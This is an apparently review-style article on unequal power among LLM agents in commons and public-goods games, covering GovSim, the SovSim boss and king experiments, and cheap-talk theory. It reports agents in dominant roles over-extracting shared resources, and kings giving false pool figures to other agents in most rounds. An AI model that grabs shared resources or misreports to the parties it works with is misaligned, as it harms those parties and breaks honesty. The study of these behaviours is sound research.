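# Agent Roles and Unequal Power in Mixed-Motive Groups of Language-Model Agents

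## Mixed-motive groups of language-model agents, and what power means in them

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that repeatedly receives observations, reasons about them in text and chooses an action or a message. A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents that act in a shared task or environment and affect one another's results. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems, including MetaGPT, whose agents work on the same piece of software as project manager, architect and developer. The agents in a group often hold unequal positions. For example, one agent may move last, see figures that the others cannot see, or have to approve a decision before anything happens. How much this inequality matters depends a good deal on whether the agents want the same thing.

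In a mixed-motive setting, the participants' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Suppose a company gives each of its five departments a purchasing agent, and all five agents draw on one yearly budget. They all do worse if the money runs out before the year ends, but each does better for its own department if its orders go through and the others' wait. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which agents of an aid organisation, two governments and a logistics firm have to deliver medical supplies together after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to keep its costs down.

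Hao and colleagues write the mixture as a weighted sum:

payoff of agent i = α × (i's private payoff) + (1 − α) × (payoff the group shares), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0 the agent works only for the group, and at α = 1 it counts only its own payoff. A purchasing agent should have α above zero, since its job is to argue for its department. Some self-interest is therefore part of the role, whereas in a group with a single common goal any selfish act is a fault. An agent is misaligned here if its actual objective differs from the one its role exists to serve. Two kinds of misaligned agent recur in the experiments. An agent with an individualistic objective cares only about its own payoff or survival. An agent with a malevolent objective tries to make its own group fail.

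### Why individual and group interest part

Two simple games isolate the conflict. In a common-pool resource game, each player can take from a shared stock, which the players can exhaust. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to give to a fund, which grows by a fixed multiplier before the players share it equally.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of the public goods game with seven LLM agents, each of which received 20 tokens a round. An agent's earnings from the fund game are

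(e − c) + m × C / N,

where e is the agent's starting sum, c its own contribution, C everyone's contributions together, m the multiplier (here 1.6) and N the number of agents sharing the fund. If all seven share one fund, a token that an agent gives becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, of which 1.6/7, or about 0.23, comes back to the giver. The giver is down 0.77 of a token whatever the other six do. When everyone gives everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and when nobody gives, each keeps 20. But a single holdout among six full contributors walks away with about 47, and the six get about 27. The dilemma arises whenever the multiplier lies between 1 and N.

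The arithmetic is the same for a common pool, except that players take instead of give. Suppose five fishers share a lake that is well below capacity, and the fish left in it double every month. If one fisher leaves a ton in the water, it becomes two tons a month later, and if all five then take equal shares, that fisher gets back only 0.4 tons. In both games, a player who withholds a contribution or takes from the pool keeps the whole private gain but bears only a fraction of the shared loss, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows.

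Repeated interaction can give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate. An agent that will fish the same lake all year benefits from leaving some fish in it, and if it overfishes, the others can retaliate by overfishing too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use standard results in game theory to prove that self-interested players can sustain the cooperative outcome if they are likely enough to meet again. Everyone taking as much as they can is also a stable outcome, so the theory doesn't predict which of the two a given group of LLM agents will reach.

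### Roles and sources of power

A role is the set of actions, information, duties and titles that a designer assigns to one agent. A power asymmetry is a difference between roles in how much each lets an agent change the group's outcome or the other agents' payoffs. The agent with the most power in an experiment is the dominant agent, and the rest are subordinate agents.

On this definition power lies in what a role lets its holder do. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, takes the same line and defines the hierarchy in a commons game by the order of moves and the rights of extraction, leaving the labels out of it. A bare label can indeed do very little. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of one model pick coloured balls from a table, simultaneously and without talking, under a rule that a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for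 it. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help. With the randomness in the model's choices switched off, the pair completed no episode with the labels and none without them, because both copies settled on the same ball, collided, and then revised their choice in the same way. Neither label told its holder which balls to take. (These agents could not talk, so nobody had the chance to give an order or to follow one.)

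An agent in the purchasing group could get power from several sources. One that draws on the budget after the others have committed to their spending controls what is left. An agent has private information if only it sees the suppliers' quotes, and a special ability if it can audit a rival's invoices. The company may let an agent reward and punish by raising or cutting next quarter's allocations, or give it a veto over large orders. The title "head of procurement" brings status if the others defer to it. An agent that collects all the requests and writes the summary may have no title, but its place in the workflow gives it power because the others decide based on what it passes along.

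### Does a role enlarge the damage, or change the conduct?

If the agent with the veto ruins the budget, it may have had a bad objective from the start, and the veto let it do more harm than an ordinary buyer could. Or perhaps it would have behaved decently as an ordinary buyer, but holding the veto made it more selfish. These two explanations are easy to confuse, and a single experiment will rarely separate them.

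An experimenter can test whether a role increases the damage by changing an agent's objective while keeping its role fixed. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) does this in the party game Werewolf, changing one player's objective at a time and going through the roles in turn. Testing whether a role changes conduct requires keeping the instructions fixed and changing the role. Borah does this by filling every seat with the same model and giving one seat greater powers. If the king is told to enrich itself while the peasants get neutral instructions, the experiment can't answer either question, because a bad result could come from the king's role or from its prompt.

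In the second design, if the rules let a peasant take up to 30 and a king up to 60, the king may take more only because its limit is higher. A fair comparison needs a measure that means the same thing for both roles, such as how often an agent takes more than an equal share of what the resource can sustain. The instructions also cannot match word for word, because each agent has to learn its own powers. The experimenter can only try to describe those powers without hinting at how to use them.

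### Harm by role

For the first question there is a natural measure. Harm by role is the fall in the group's result when the agent in a given role is misaligned, compared with the same group fully aligned:

harm(role) = result with all agents aligned − result with the agent in that role misaligned.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the five purchasing agents stay within budget in 80% of simulated years when all of them are aligned. If only one ordinary buyer has an individualistic objective, that rate falls to 70%. If only the agent that draws last has that objective, it falls to 45%. The harm is 10 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second, so the role adds 25 points.

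That subtraction is only fair if the model, the misaligned objective and the aligned baseline are the same in both cases. It also needs many runs. With 30 simulated years per condition (Fauchard and colleagues played 30 games per setting), the 95% margin of error on each of these harms would be a little over 20 points either way, so the buyer's 10 points could be due to chance.

Harm by role also measures only the loss if the holder is misaligned, not how likely that is. The second question, about conduct, addresses the likelihood. If having the last draw made its holder selfish in one year out of ten, while ordinary buyers became selfish in one year out of fifty, the expected losses would be 3.5 points and 0.2 points. The last mover's expected loss would be more than seventeen times the buyer's, although its harm is only three and a half times as large.

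### Groups of equals

The baseline is a group in which no agent has special powers, and much of the work on such groups builds on a simulation called GovSim. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of one model share a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, the catches become public, and the agents discuss them freely. This discussion is cheap talk, meaning that the messages are not binding and do not directly change payoffs. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock is gone for good. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. A run counts as a survival if the resource lasts twelve months.

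Most of the fifteen models failed badly. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Nearly all the weaker models used up the resource within the first two months. Piatti and colleagues blamed poor foresight more than greed. Models that could work out a sustainable catch lasted longer, and agents survived four months longer on average when a sentence added to each one's memory stated how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Communication also helped, as agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22%.

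One of their tests comes close to measuring the harm an agent can do when no agent has a special role. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to form a norm for sharing, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (eight of fifteen runs) to 33.3% (five of fifteen). The newcomer had also missed the months in which the others formed their norm, so its selfish objective may not account for the whole drop.

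Models that reasoned more did not always cooperate more. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where the prompts set no goal, Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens and GPT-4o gave 13.7. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave only 9.2 and 5.4. (The agents could also choose each round whether to join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another, and the averages cover both choices.) Tewolde and colleagues later tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games played only once. These models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. But the prompt told them to maximise their own points, which in a one-shot public goods game means defecting, so the result is weak evidence of a selfish disposition. On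 a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation, the groups scored 0.07 in the basic games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts.

The payoff rule matters just as much. Borah's control condition has four equal agents sharing a renewable pool. Five of the six models in its main results, including GPT-4o, survived every run, and o4-mini survived 40% of its runs. These survival rates are much higher than GovSim's, but the two sets of rates are not comparable because agents give up far less by holding back in Borah's game. Taking three dollars from Borah's pool earns the taker 1 point, while leaving them there immediately earns all four agents 0.75 of a point each. A fish left in GovSim's lake earns nothing until somebody catches it. Harm figures also mean little without the baseline from their own experiment.

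A closer successor to the original fishery suggests that groups of equal agents running newer models are still fragile. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Each of five agents needed seven units of fish a round to survive, 35 in all, from a lake that could yield 50. All five survived twelve rounds in only 52.5% of runs. Letting the agents write and vote on their own laws raised this to 75%, though the gain is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the six comparisons made. When the lake shrank so that supply over the whole run only just matched need, the figure was 5% with or without laws.

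Larger groups also do worse when the agents are equals. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, consider cases where many users' AI assistants share an online service that slows down under load. They had three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies in advance as code, then simulated users who copy whichever model and attitude, selfish or collective, earn more. In larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish strategies and everyone did poorly. One might expect this from their public goods game. When contributions are doubled and split equally, a contributor gets back half of each token in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64.

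Finally, agents with equal rights that run on the same model can fail without any greed, because they think alike. Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim without communication between agents. When each agent tried to predict the others and respond to the prediction, the group's total gain was 207. The gain was 400 when each agent worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and took the part that its public role indicated. Different roles can therefore help even agents with equal rights, if the agents use them to divide the work.

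## Control over a shared resource

When purchasing agents take turns drawing on a shared budget, the last one controls whatever the others have left. Economists studied this kind of power in people before anyone tested it on LLM agents, and the main LLM experiment takes its rules from their studies.

### Bosses and kings among people

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put university students in anonymous groups of four and gave each group a pool of $120. A student could take up to $30 from it, in steps of $3, but received only $1 for every $3 that left the pool. The four then shared the rest of the pool equally, so each student earned

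(own taking) / 3 + (pool left at the end) / 4.

Taking $3 therefore earns the taker a net $0.25 and costs the group as a whole $2. A group earns $120 if it leaves the pool alone and $40 if it empties the pool. Each group played only once, so a purely selfish student would take the full $30.

In the symmetric version of the game, all four students chose at the same time. In the boss version, three "workers" chose first, and the boss then saw what they had taken and chose under the same $30 limit. In the king version, three "peasants" chose first, and the king could then take any amount of what was left. Nine groups played the symmetric version, eight played with a boss and nineteen with a king.

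Groups with a boss earned less on average than symmetric groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). Groups with a king earned significantly less than either. The peasants were partly responsible, since they left less in the pool than the players in symmetric groups did (p = 0.02). They had an incentive to leave less, because leaving $3 in the pool costs a player only $0.25 if everyone will share it, but a full dollar, which goes to the king, if a king is going to empty it.

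The average peasant took $16.59, leaving $13.41 of the $30 allowance. The average king took about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants had left. Cox and colleagues write that kings took $18.16 on average, but the quantity they plot is 30 minus the king's extraction, so the $18.16 counts only what a king took beyond the ordinary $30 limit. With those averages, a group earned about $55, not far above the $40 it would have earned by emptying the pool.

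Cox and colleagues also ran a reversed version of each game, in which every student started with $10 of private money and each dollar put into a common fund tripled. The possible payoffs were identical to those in the pool game. Peasants contributed an average of $15.84 to the fund (after tripling), about as much as peasants left in the pool in the other game, yet kings took only $0.63 from it. Cox and colleagues propose reciprocity as the explanation. The fund contains only what the peasants gave, so the king has a kindness to repay, whereas the pool starts full and the king sees only how much the peasants have removed. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013), a later paper from the same research group, also reports that unequal power reduced the group's earnings significantly more when players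 took from a pool than when they gave to a fund. The LLM experiment uses only the pool, the setting where human kings abused unequal power most.

### The same game with LLM agents

SovSim, the simulation Borah built, extends the pool game to twelve rounds, with four LLM agents as players. The limits and the payoff formula are unchanged, and the agents collect a payoff every round. (Payoffs are in points below, to distinguish them from the dollars in the pool.) After each round, the remaining pool doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool falls to zero permanently. Starting from a full pool, a group can therefore take $60 a round, or $15 per agent, indefinitely.

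The agents play four games, three of which follow the human versions: one with four equal "citizens", one with a boss, and one with a king. The fourth also has a king, but only the king sees the true size of the pool. Before the peasants choose, the king tells them a size, which may be false. After they choose, the king takes as much as it likes from the real pool.

All agents in a group are copies of one model and cannot talk to each other. Their prompts explain the rules and the payoff formula but don't set a goal. Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Each cell below shows the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds, followed by the average total payoff of the four agents, except in the last column, which shows the average share of the remaining pool that the king took per round in the ordinary king game.

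| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Announcing king | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 1,052 | 100%, 1,083 | 100%, 953 | 60%, 640 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 100%, 925 | 100%, 942 | 0%, 185 | 0%, 178 | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 1,032 | 0%, 195 | 0%, 42 | 0%, 46 | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100%, 920 | 40%, 512 | 0%, 62 | 0%, 60 | 40% |
| o3 | 100%, 929 | 40%, 704 | 40%, 551 | 20%, 587 | 42% |
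| o4-mini | 40%, 611 | 0%, 312 | 0%, 54 | 0%, 49 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100%, 931 | 100%, 938 | 60%, 784 | 60%, 863 | 26% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100%, 901 | 100%, 904 | 0%, 40 | 0%, 40 | 100% |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 100%, 920 | 40%, 345 | 0%, 118 | 0%, 40 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100%, 694 | 100%, 988 | 0%, 40 | 0%, 40 | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100%, 920 | 100%, 909 | 100%, 916 | 0%, 200 | 15% |

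Across all the models, 52 of 55 groups of equals survived, compared with 36 of 55 groups with a boss, 15 with a king, and 7 with an announcing king.

These totals make the evidence look larger than it is. Borah switched off the randomness in the models' choices, and several models then behaved identically in all five runs. Gemma-3-27B's king, for example, took the whole remaining pool in the first round every time, so its five runs amount to one observation. Even if the runs were independent, five survivals out of five would be compatible with a true survival rate of about 50%. The general direction is still clear. In a regression on the first six models in the table, a boss shortened the pool's life by 3.2 rounds on average and a king by 6.9, and both effects were highly significant. For GPT-4o and o3 separately, no difference between any two games was statistically significant. When Borah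 turned the randomness back on for two models, GPT-4o-mini's groups still never survived a king, and GPT-4o's survived in four runs out of five at the two highest randomness settings.

### What the last mover stands to gain

Because the game repeats, a selfish king should take everything only in the last round. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 points for that and another 15 as a quarter of the $60 left in the pool, or 20 in total. The $60 then doubles to $120, and the king can do the same next round. Over twelve rounds that comes to 240 points, against 25 for emptying the pool at once. Taking everything in the last round adds 5 points.

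An early collapse therefore usually hurts the king too. In the first round, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left about $76 on average and its king took about $73 of that, which earned it roughly 25 points. An ordinary citizen in a group of equals running the same model earned 258 over the whole game. A purely selfish king that planned ahead would have kept the pool from collapsing.

But the calculation assumes that the peasants hold back. In the first round, o4-mini's peasants took $27 each, leaving the king $39. The king would earn 13 points by taking all of it and 9.75 points by taking nothing. Taking nothing would let the pool recover to $78, but peasants who again took $27 each would empty it before the king's next turn. A king who expects this should take the $39 now. Likewise, peasants who expect the king to take everything have no reason to leave anything. Either side can start the collapse,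 and neither can promise to hold back because SovSim's agents cannot talk.

### A boss with no special allowance

The boss game gives the cleanest evidence on whether a role changes conduct. A boss and a citizen have the same $30 limit and the same payoff formula, and the same model plays both. The boss differs only in moving last, with the workers' choices in view. Borah counted how often each agent took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain, which is $15 when the pool is full. GPT-5 did so in 8.3% of its turns as a citizen and in 100% as a boss. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the share rose from 8.3% to 98.3%, and for Gemini-3.1-Flash from 8.3% to 85%. GPT-4o barely changed (6.7% and 8.3%), and o3 went from 8.9% to 25.2%. (The recurring 8.3% is one turn in twelve. It fits citizens who take $15 each until the last round and then, with no future left to protect, take $30.)

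Taking more than an equal share didn't necessarily destroy the pool. GPT-5's workers took about $9 each and its boss about $30, and the pool could sustain the total of $57. All five groups survived, and their total payoff was slightly higher than that of GPT-5's groups of equals. But the boss earned 25.75 points a round and each worker only 18.75. If the boss had taken $15, like a citizen, it would have earned just 1.25 points less per round, and the three workers together would have earned 11.25 more. The 100% survival rate doesn't measure this inequality. In five of the eleven models, a group with a boss earned more in total than a group of equals, so anyone who looked only at the group's result could conclude that a boss does no harm.

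With other models, the workers also helped deplete the pool, and it collapsed. GPT-4o-mini's citizens never took more than their share, but its workers did in 59% of their turns and its boss in 90%, and no group survived.

### A king without a limit

Some models that kept the pool going with a boss failed once the limit was removed. GPT-5's groups survived every run with a boss but lasted only 3.8 rounds on average with a king. The groups of Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B also survived every run with a boss, but their kings emptied the pool in round one. Across the first six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. Borah compared 30 pairs of runs; the group with the boss lasted longer in 22 of them, and the group with the king lasted longer in only one. A hard limit thus protected the pool without a change to the agent's objective. It also makes it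 difficult to tell whether kings were greedier than bosses, because a boss that took $30 might have taken $70 if the rules had allowed it.

Not every king abused its position. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round until the eleventh and about $75 in the last, and all five of its groups survived. Gemini-3.1-Flash's king was more restrained, taking more than an equal share in only one of twelve rounds, while its peasants did so in every round. The peasants in effect used up most of the sustainable catch before the king's turn, and the king took less as a result. In GPT-5's boss game, the workers gave way instead. Moving last therefore doesn't guarantee the larger share. A last mover that wants to keep the pool from collapsing can see exactly how much it has to leave, and the others can exploit that by taking more first.

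Borah reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of the remaining pool that the dominant agent (the king) took and the number of rounds the pool lasted, and concludes that the most powerful agent largely decides what happens to the resource. Part of this correlation follows from the rules. The pool collapses by definition when less than $12 is left, so a king who takes everything ends the game. Averaging over rounds strengthens the correlation, because taking $75 in round one ends the game and sets the king's whole average, while taking $75 in the last of twelve rounds hardly affects it. The measure can also make a destructive king look moderate. Llama-3.3-70B's king took $60 of the $75 left in the first round and nothing in the second, after which the pool was gone. Its average share is 40%, about the same as that of o3's king, whose pools lasted more than three times as long.

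Varying the king and the peasants separately, for example by putting a GPT-4o king over o4-mini peasants, would better show who is responsible. SovSim has no mixed groups, so a model's result always combines how it behaves as a king with how it behaves under one. It also has no deliberately misaligned agents, so it cannot measure how much harm such agents would do in each role. Its peasants cannot complain, bargain or impose a penalty. They can respond to a greedy king only by taking more themselves, which makes the collapse come sooner. The results therefore apply to an agent that can take from the pool at will, not to a manager that can punish the others but has no access to the resource.

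### When the king announces the size of the pool

In the announcement game, kings played by the first six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds (93.9%). Four of these models never announced the true amount, while o3 gave a false figure in 90.7% of rounds and o4-mini in three of six. Five of the six models understated the pool, GPT-4o by an average of $17 and o3 by an average of $44, while GPT-4o-mini overstated it. In its three false announcements, o4-mini was off by the full $120, reporting a full pool as empty.

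The high rate is poor evidence that these models are inclined to lie. The king's prompt includes a statement that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value" and a request to explain its strategy for the announcement. The peasants also know that the figure may be false. A false announcement is therefore closer to a bluff in a card game than to a report that an agent falsifies on its own initiative. The average also depends heavily on GPT-4o and o3, which sustained their pools longest and so account for 83 of the 115 rounds.

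A king may give a false figure to protect the pool rather than out of greed, because peasants who think the pool is small may take less. o3's kings almost always gave false figures, yet they took a smaller share of the remaining pool than in the ordinary king game (21% against 42%), and their pools lasted slightly longer on average. These differences may be due to chance, with five runs per game. Even so, counting false announcements does not distinguish a king who is protecting the pool from one who is keeping it for itself.

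For the first six models, Borah concludes that misreporting mainly redistributes the resource rather than destroying it. With announcements, the pool's average life fell by 0.7 rounds, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The king's average share of the remaining pool rose significantly, from 56% to 65%, and payoffs became less equal. But that analysis leaves out Gemini-3.1-Flash. Without announcements, its peasants took more than their share in every round, its king held back, and all five groups survived. With announcements, the king always took more than its share, the peasants never did, and the pool was gone in three rounds. The power to misreport turned the best result in the king game into a complete failure, but the five runs were again identical, so this is only one case.

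### Greed, short sight or the word "king"

In the GovSim fishery, Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to models that could not work out the consequences of overfishing. Borah checked six models for this with separate tests of 50 questions each. All six were nearly perfect at computing the next round's pool, and they chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% at picking a sustainable amount to take, although its pools lasted only about one round under a king. Some models had more trouble spotting a false announcement. GPT-4o-mini was right in only 6% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 4%. o4-mini got every case right, but its groups still collapsed almost immediately.

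So these models had the knowledge they needed, at least when a question asked for it, but they didn't necessarily use it as players. The prompts give the payoff formula under the words "Your Payoff This Month", and GPT-4o-mini's king, with $78 available, reasoned that it would take $72 to maximise its payoff. Taking $72 does earn 25.5 of the 26 points possible that month, but it leaves $6, which is too little for the pool to recover. The prompt also included the number of months remaining and the fact that the pool would double, so the king could have calculated its payoff over the remaining months, but apparently it didn't.

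Borah also examined the reasoning that the agents wrote before each choice. Two people labelled 360 samples from six models as prosocial (considering the others' welfare or the joint result) or individualistic (aiming at the agent's own payoff). Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). GPT-5's reasoning was 80% prosocial as a boss, 25% as a king and 0% as an announcing king. The figures for the same roles were 83%, 78% and 14% for o3, and 78%, 90% and 50% for GPT-4o.

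Borah concludes from these results that subordinates reason more prosocially than the agents above them, but the figures only partly support this. With o3, bosses and kings were more prosocial than workers (68%) and peasants (62%). The clear shift towards self-interest comes in the announcement game, where the prompt raises the possibility of misleading the others. The percentages are also uncertain. Borah describes ten samples for each combination of model, game and role, but ten samples with one label each cannot produce values such as 83% or 78%, so either some samples must have dropped out or the procedure must have differed from the description.

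Concern for the others and patient self-interest can produce similar explanations for restraint. In round eleven, a GPT-4o king explained its restraint by the need to keep the pool stable and maximise long-term payoffs. In round twelve, the last round, it wrote that there was no longer any need to consider sustainability, and took most of what was left. Its peasants gave similar reasoning in that round. A king that had held back for the peasants' sake would have had just as much reason to do so in round twelve. GPT-4o's good record therefore looks more like sound planning than generosity, and the same agent might behave quite differently in a task where it could take the resource and leave without later consequences.

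The models may also have been acting out what kings do in stories. Borah tested this by replaying the king game under the same rules with neutral names, such as "Agent D" for the king and "Agent A" for a peasant. GPT-4o-mini's groups still collapsed in all five runs, with the last mover taking 98% of the remaining pool (96% with the original names). GPT-4o's groups still survived all five, and the last mover took 30% in both versions. For these two models, then, the powers mattered rather than the names. But Borah chose them because they were the extremes, and a royal title can hardly worsen the outcome for a model that already destroys the pool every time. Models with a less settled response, such as o3 or GPT-5, would have made a more sensitive test. The result also doesn't show whether agents defer to a title, because SovSim's king never gives an order.

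### Are LLM kings greedier than human ones?

Human kings took about $48 in the first round of the king game, which the original paper reports as $18.16 beyond $30. Borah treats the $18.16 as the total when comparing human kings with language models. Two of Borah's findings depend on this error: that GPT-4o's king was closest to people, at $17.40, and that the Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini kings took three to four times as much as human kings.

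The peasants' figures have a similar problem. Borah gives values from $3 to $18 for the amount that "peasants leave" and describes it as what remained in the pool when the king moved. This cannot be right, because three peasants who can take at most $30 each always leave at least $30 of the $120. The values do fit what each peasant left of the $30 it could take. For example, GPT-4o's figure is $18, and one of its kings later described peasants who took $12 each and left $84. With both corrections, the averages are as follows.

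| Group | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $16.59 | $70.23 | $48.16 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $84.00 | $17.40 | 21% |
| o3 | $19.80 | $60.60 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $73.20 | $25.80 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $39.00 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $75.00 | $60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $75.60 | $72.60 | 96% |

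Four of the six LLM kings took less than the human average, and the other two took about 25% and 50% more. Measured as a share of what the peasants left, o4-mini's king also took slightly more than the human figure. These results don't show that GPT-4o or o3 is kinder than the students, because a human king played only once, so restraint benefited only the peasants, while an LLM king in its first round had eleven more to play and could expect to profit from holding back. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) provides a closer benchmark because its human groups played repeatedly. Unequal power still reduced the groups' earnings, most of all when players took from a common pool, and in that version the players who moved first earned less than the one who moved last.

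## Private information and special abilities

Suppose only one agent in the purchasing group sees the suppliers' quotes. It has the same allowance as everyone else and no veto, but the others have to plan their orders around what it tells them, so its power depends on whether they believe it. Borah's announcing king doesn't isolate this kind of power, because the king could also take whatever it liked from the pool. Economic theory treats private information separately from other sources of power, and experimenters can use party games with hidden roles to study it in LLM agents.

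### When to believe an interested speaker

In cheap talk, a false statement is as easy to make as a true one. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener should believe it anyway. In the paper's example, a job applicant called Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants an able applicant in a demanding job and a less able one in an easy job. If Sally would also be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

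*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between parties whose interests only partly agree. Suppose a department's true need lies anywhere between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only its purchasing agent knows the figure. A budget agent wants to grant exactly what the department needs. The purchasing agent wants $12,000 more than that, and both agents know it. The budget agent therefore cannot rely on an exact figure from the purchasing agent. If the budget agent believed the figure, the purchasing agent would add $12,000 to the true need, and if the budget agent subtracted $12,000 to compensate, the purchasing agent would add $24,000.

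Vague statements can still be credible. Suppose the buyer can say only "below $26,000" or "above $26,000", and the budget agent grants the average need in that range, which is $13,000 or $63,000. A buyer that needs $20,000 wants $32,000. If it tells the truth, it gets $19,000 less than it wants, and if it lies, it gets $31,000 more. In this model too much is as bad as too little, so the buyer tells the truth. The dividing line has to be at $26,000 because a buyer with exactly that need wants $38,000, which is halfway between the two grants.

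In general, let the state run from 0 to 1 and let b be the speaker's bias (0.12 in the example). Each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, and the largest possible number of ranges is

−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

That gives seven ranges at b = 0.01, two at b = 0.12, and one at b = 0.25 or above, where the speaker can't convey any information.

The buyer gains nothing from its secret on average. The budget agent grants the average need in each range, so over many years the department gets what it needs on average, without the extra $12,000. The imprecision hurts both sides, and Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that before the speaker learns the facts both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. Private information therefore lets its holder tilt decisions in its own favour only if the listener fails to allow for the holder's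 bias, either because it trusts the holder too much or because it doesn't know that their interests differ.

Listeners can also trust too little. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring all talk is always an equilibrium. If the employer never listens, Sally may as well babble, and if she babbles, the employer is right not to listen. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when interests agree, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe what was said. People tend to trust too much, however. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human speakers revealed more than the theory predicts and listeners relied too heavily on messages even when they knew the speaker's incentives.

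### LLM agents as informed speakers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the speaker's part in this model to eight LLMs, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The messages revealed far more than the theory allows. On a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for full revelation, they averaged 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at 0.12, while the most informative equilibria score 0.53 and 0.18. (These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.)

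However, the models typically stated the true value plus their bias rather than the true value itself. A listener who knows this habit can subtract the bias and recover the truth, as did the listener in this study, a statistical model fitted to the messages. A listener who took the number at face value would do what the speaker wanted. The study had no LLM listeners, so it doesn't show which would happen in a group of agents. The number may also have been a request for an action rather than a claim about the state, since the true value plus the bias is the action the speaker prefers under the payoff rule.

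Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. When given a hint about the number of ranges in the equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the others in at most 0.5%. So the reasoning models could work out the ranges that the theory predicts, but they didn't use them without the hint.

An informed agent may also gain from speaking first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) attributes the dominance of informed senders partly to their proposing first, and supports this with tests on o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Of five models, these were the two whose answers already correlated well with published theory, so their agreement with another theoretical prediction is weaker evidence than it looks.

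### What one detective is worth

In the party game Mafia, a hidden minority knows its own members and the majority knows nothing. The town votes each day to eliminate one player, and the mafia kills a citizen each night. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, prove that without any detective the town can do no better than to eliminate players at random. With R players, of whom M belong to the mafia, the quantity M(M − 1)/R then stays constant on average from round to round. If M is far below the square root of R, this quantity starts near zero and the mafia usually dies out. If M is far above it, the mafia usually ends up in the majority. In their simulations the two sides had even odds at about 0.64√R, which is only 64 mafiosi in a town of 10,000. (*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) objects that the theorem fails under the conditions as stated, but confirms its conclusion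 by another route.)

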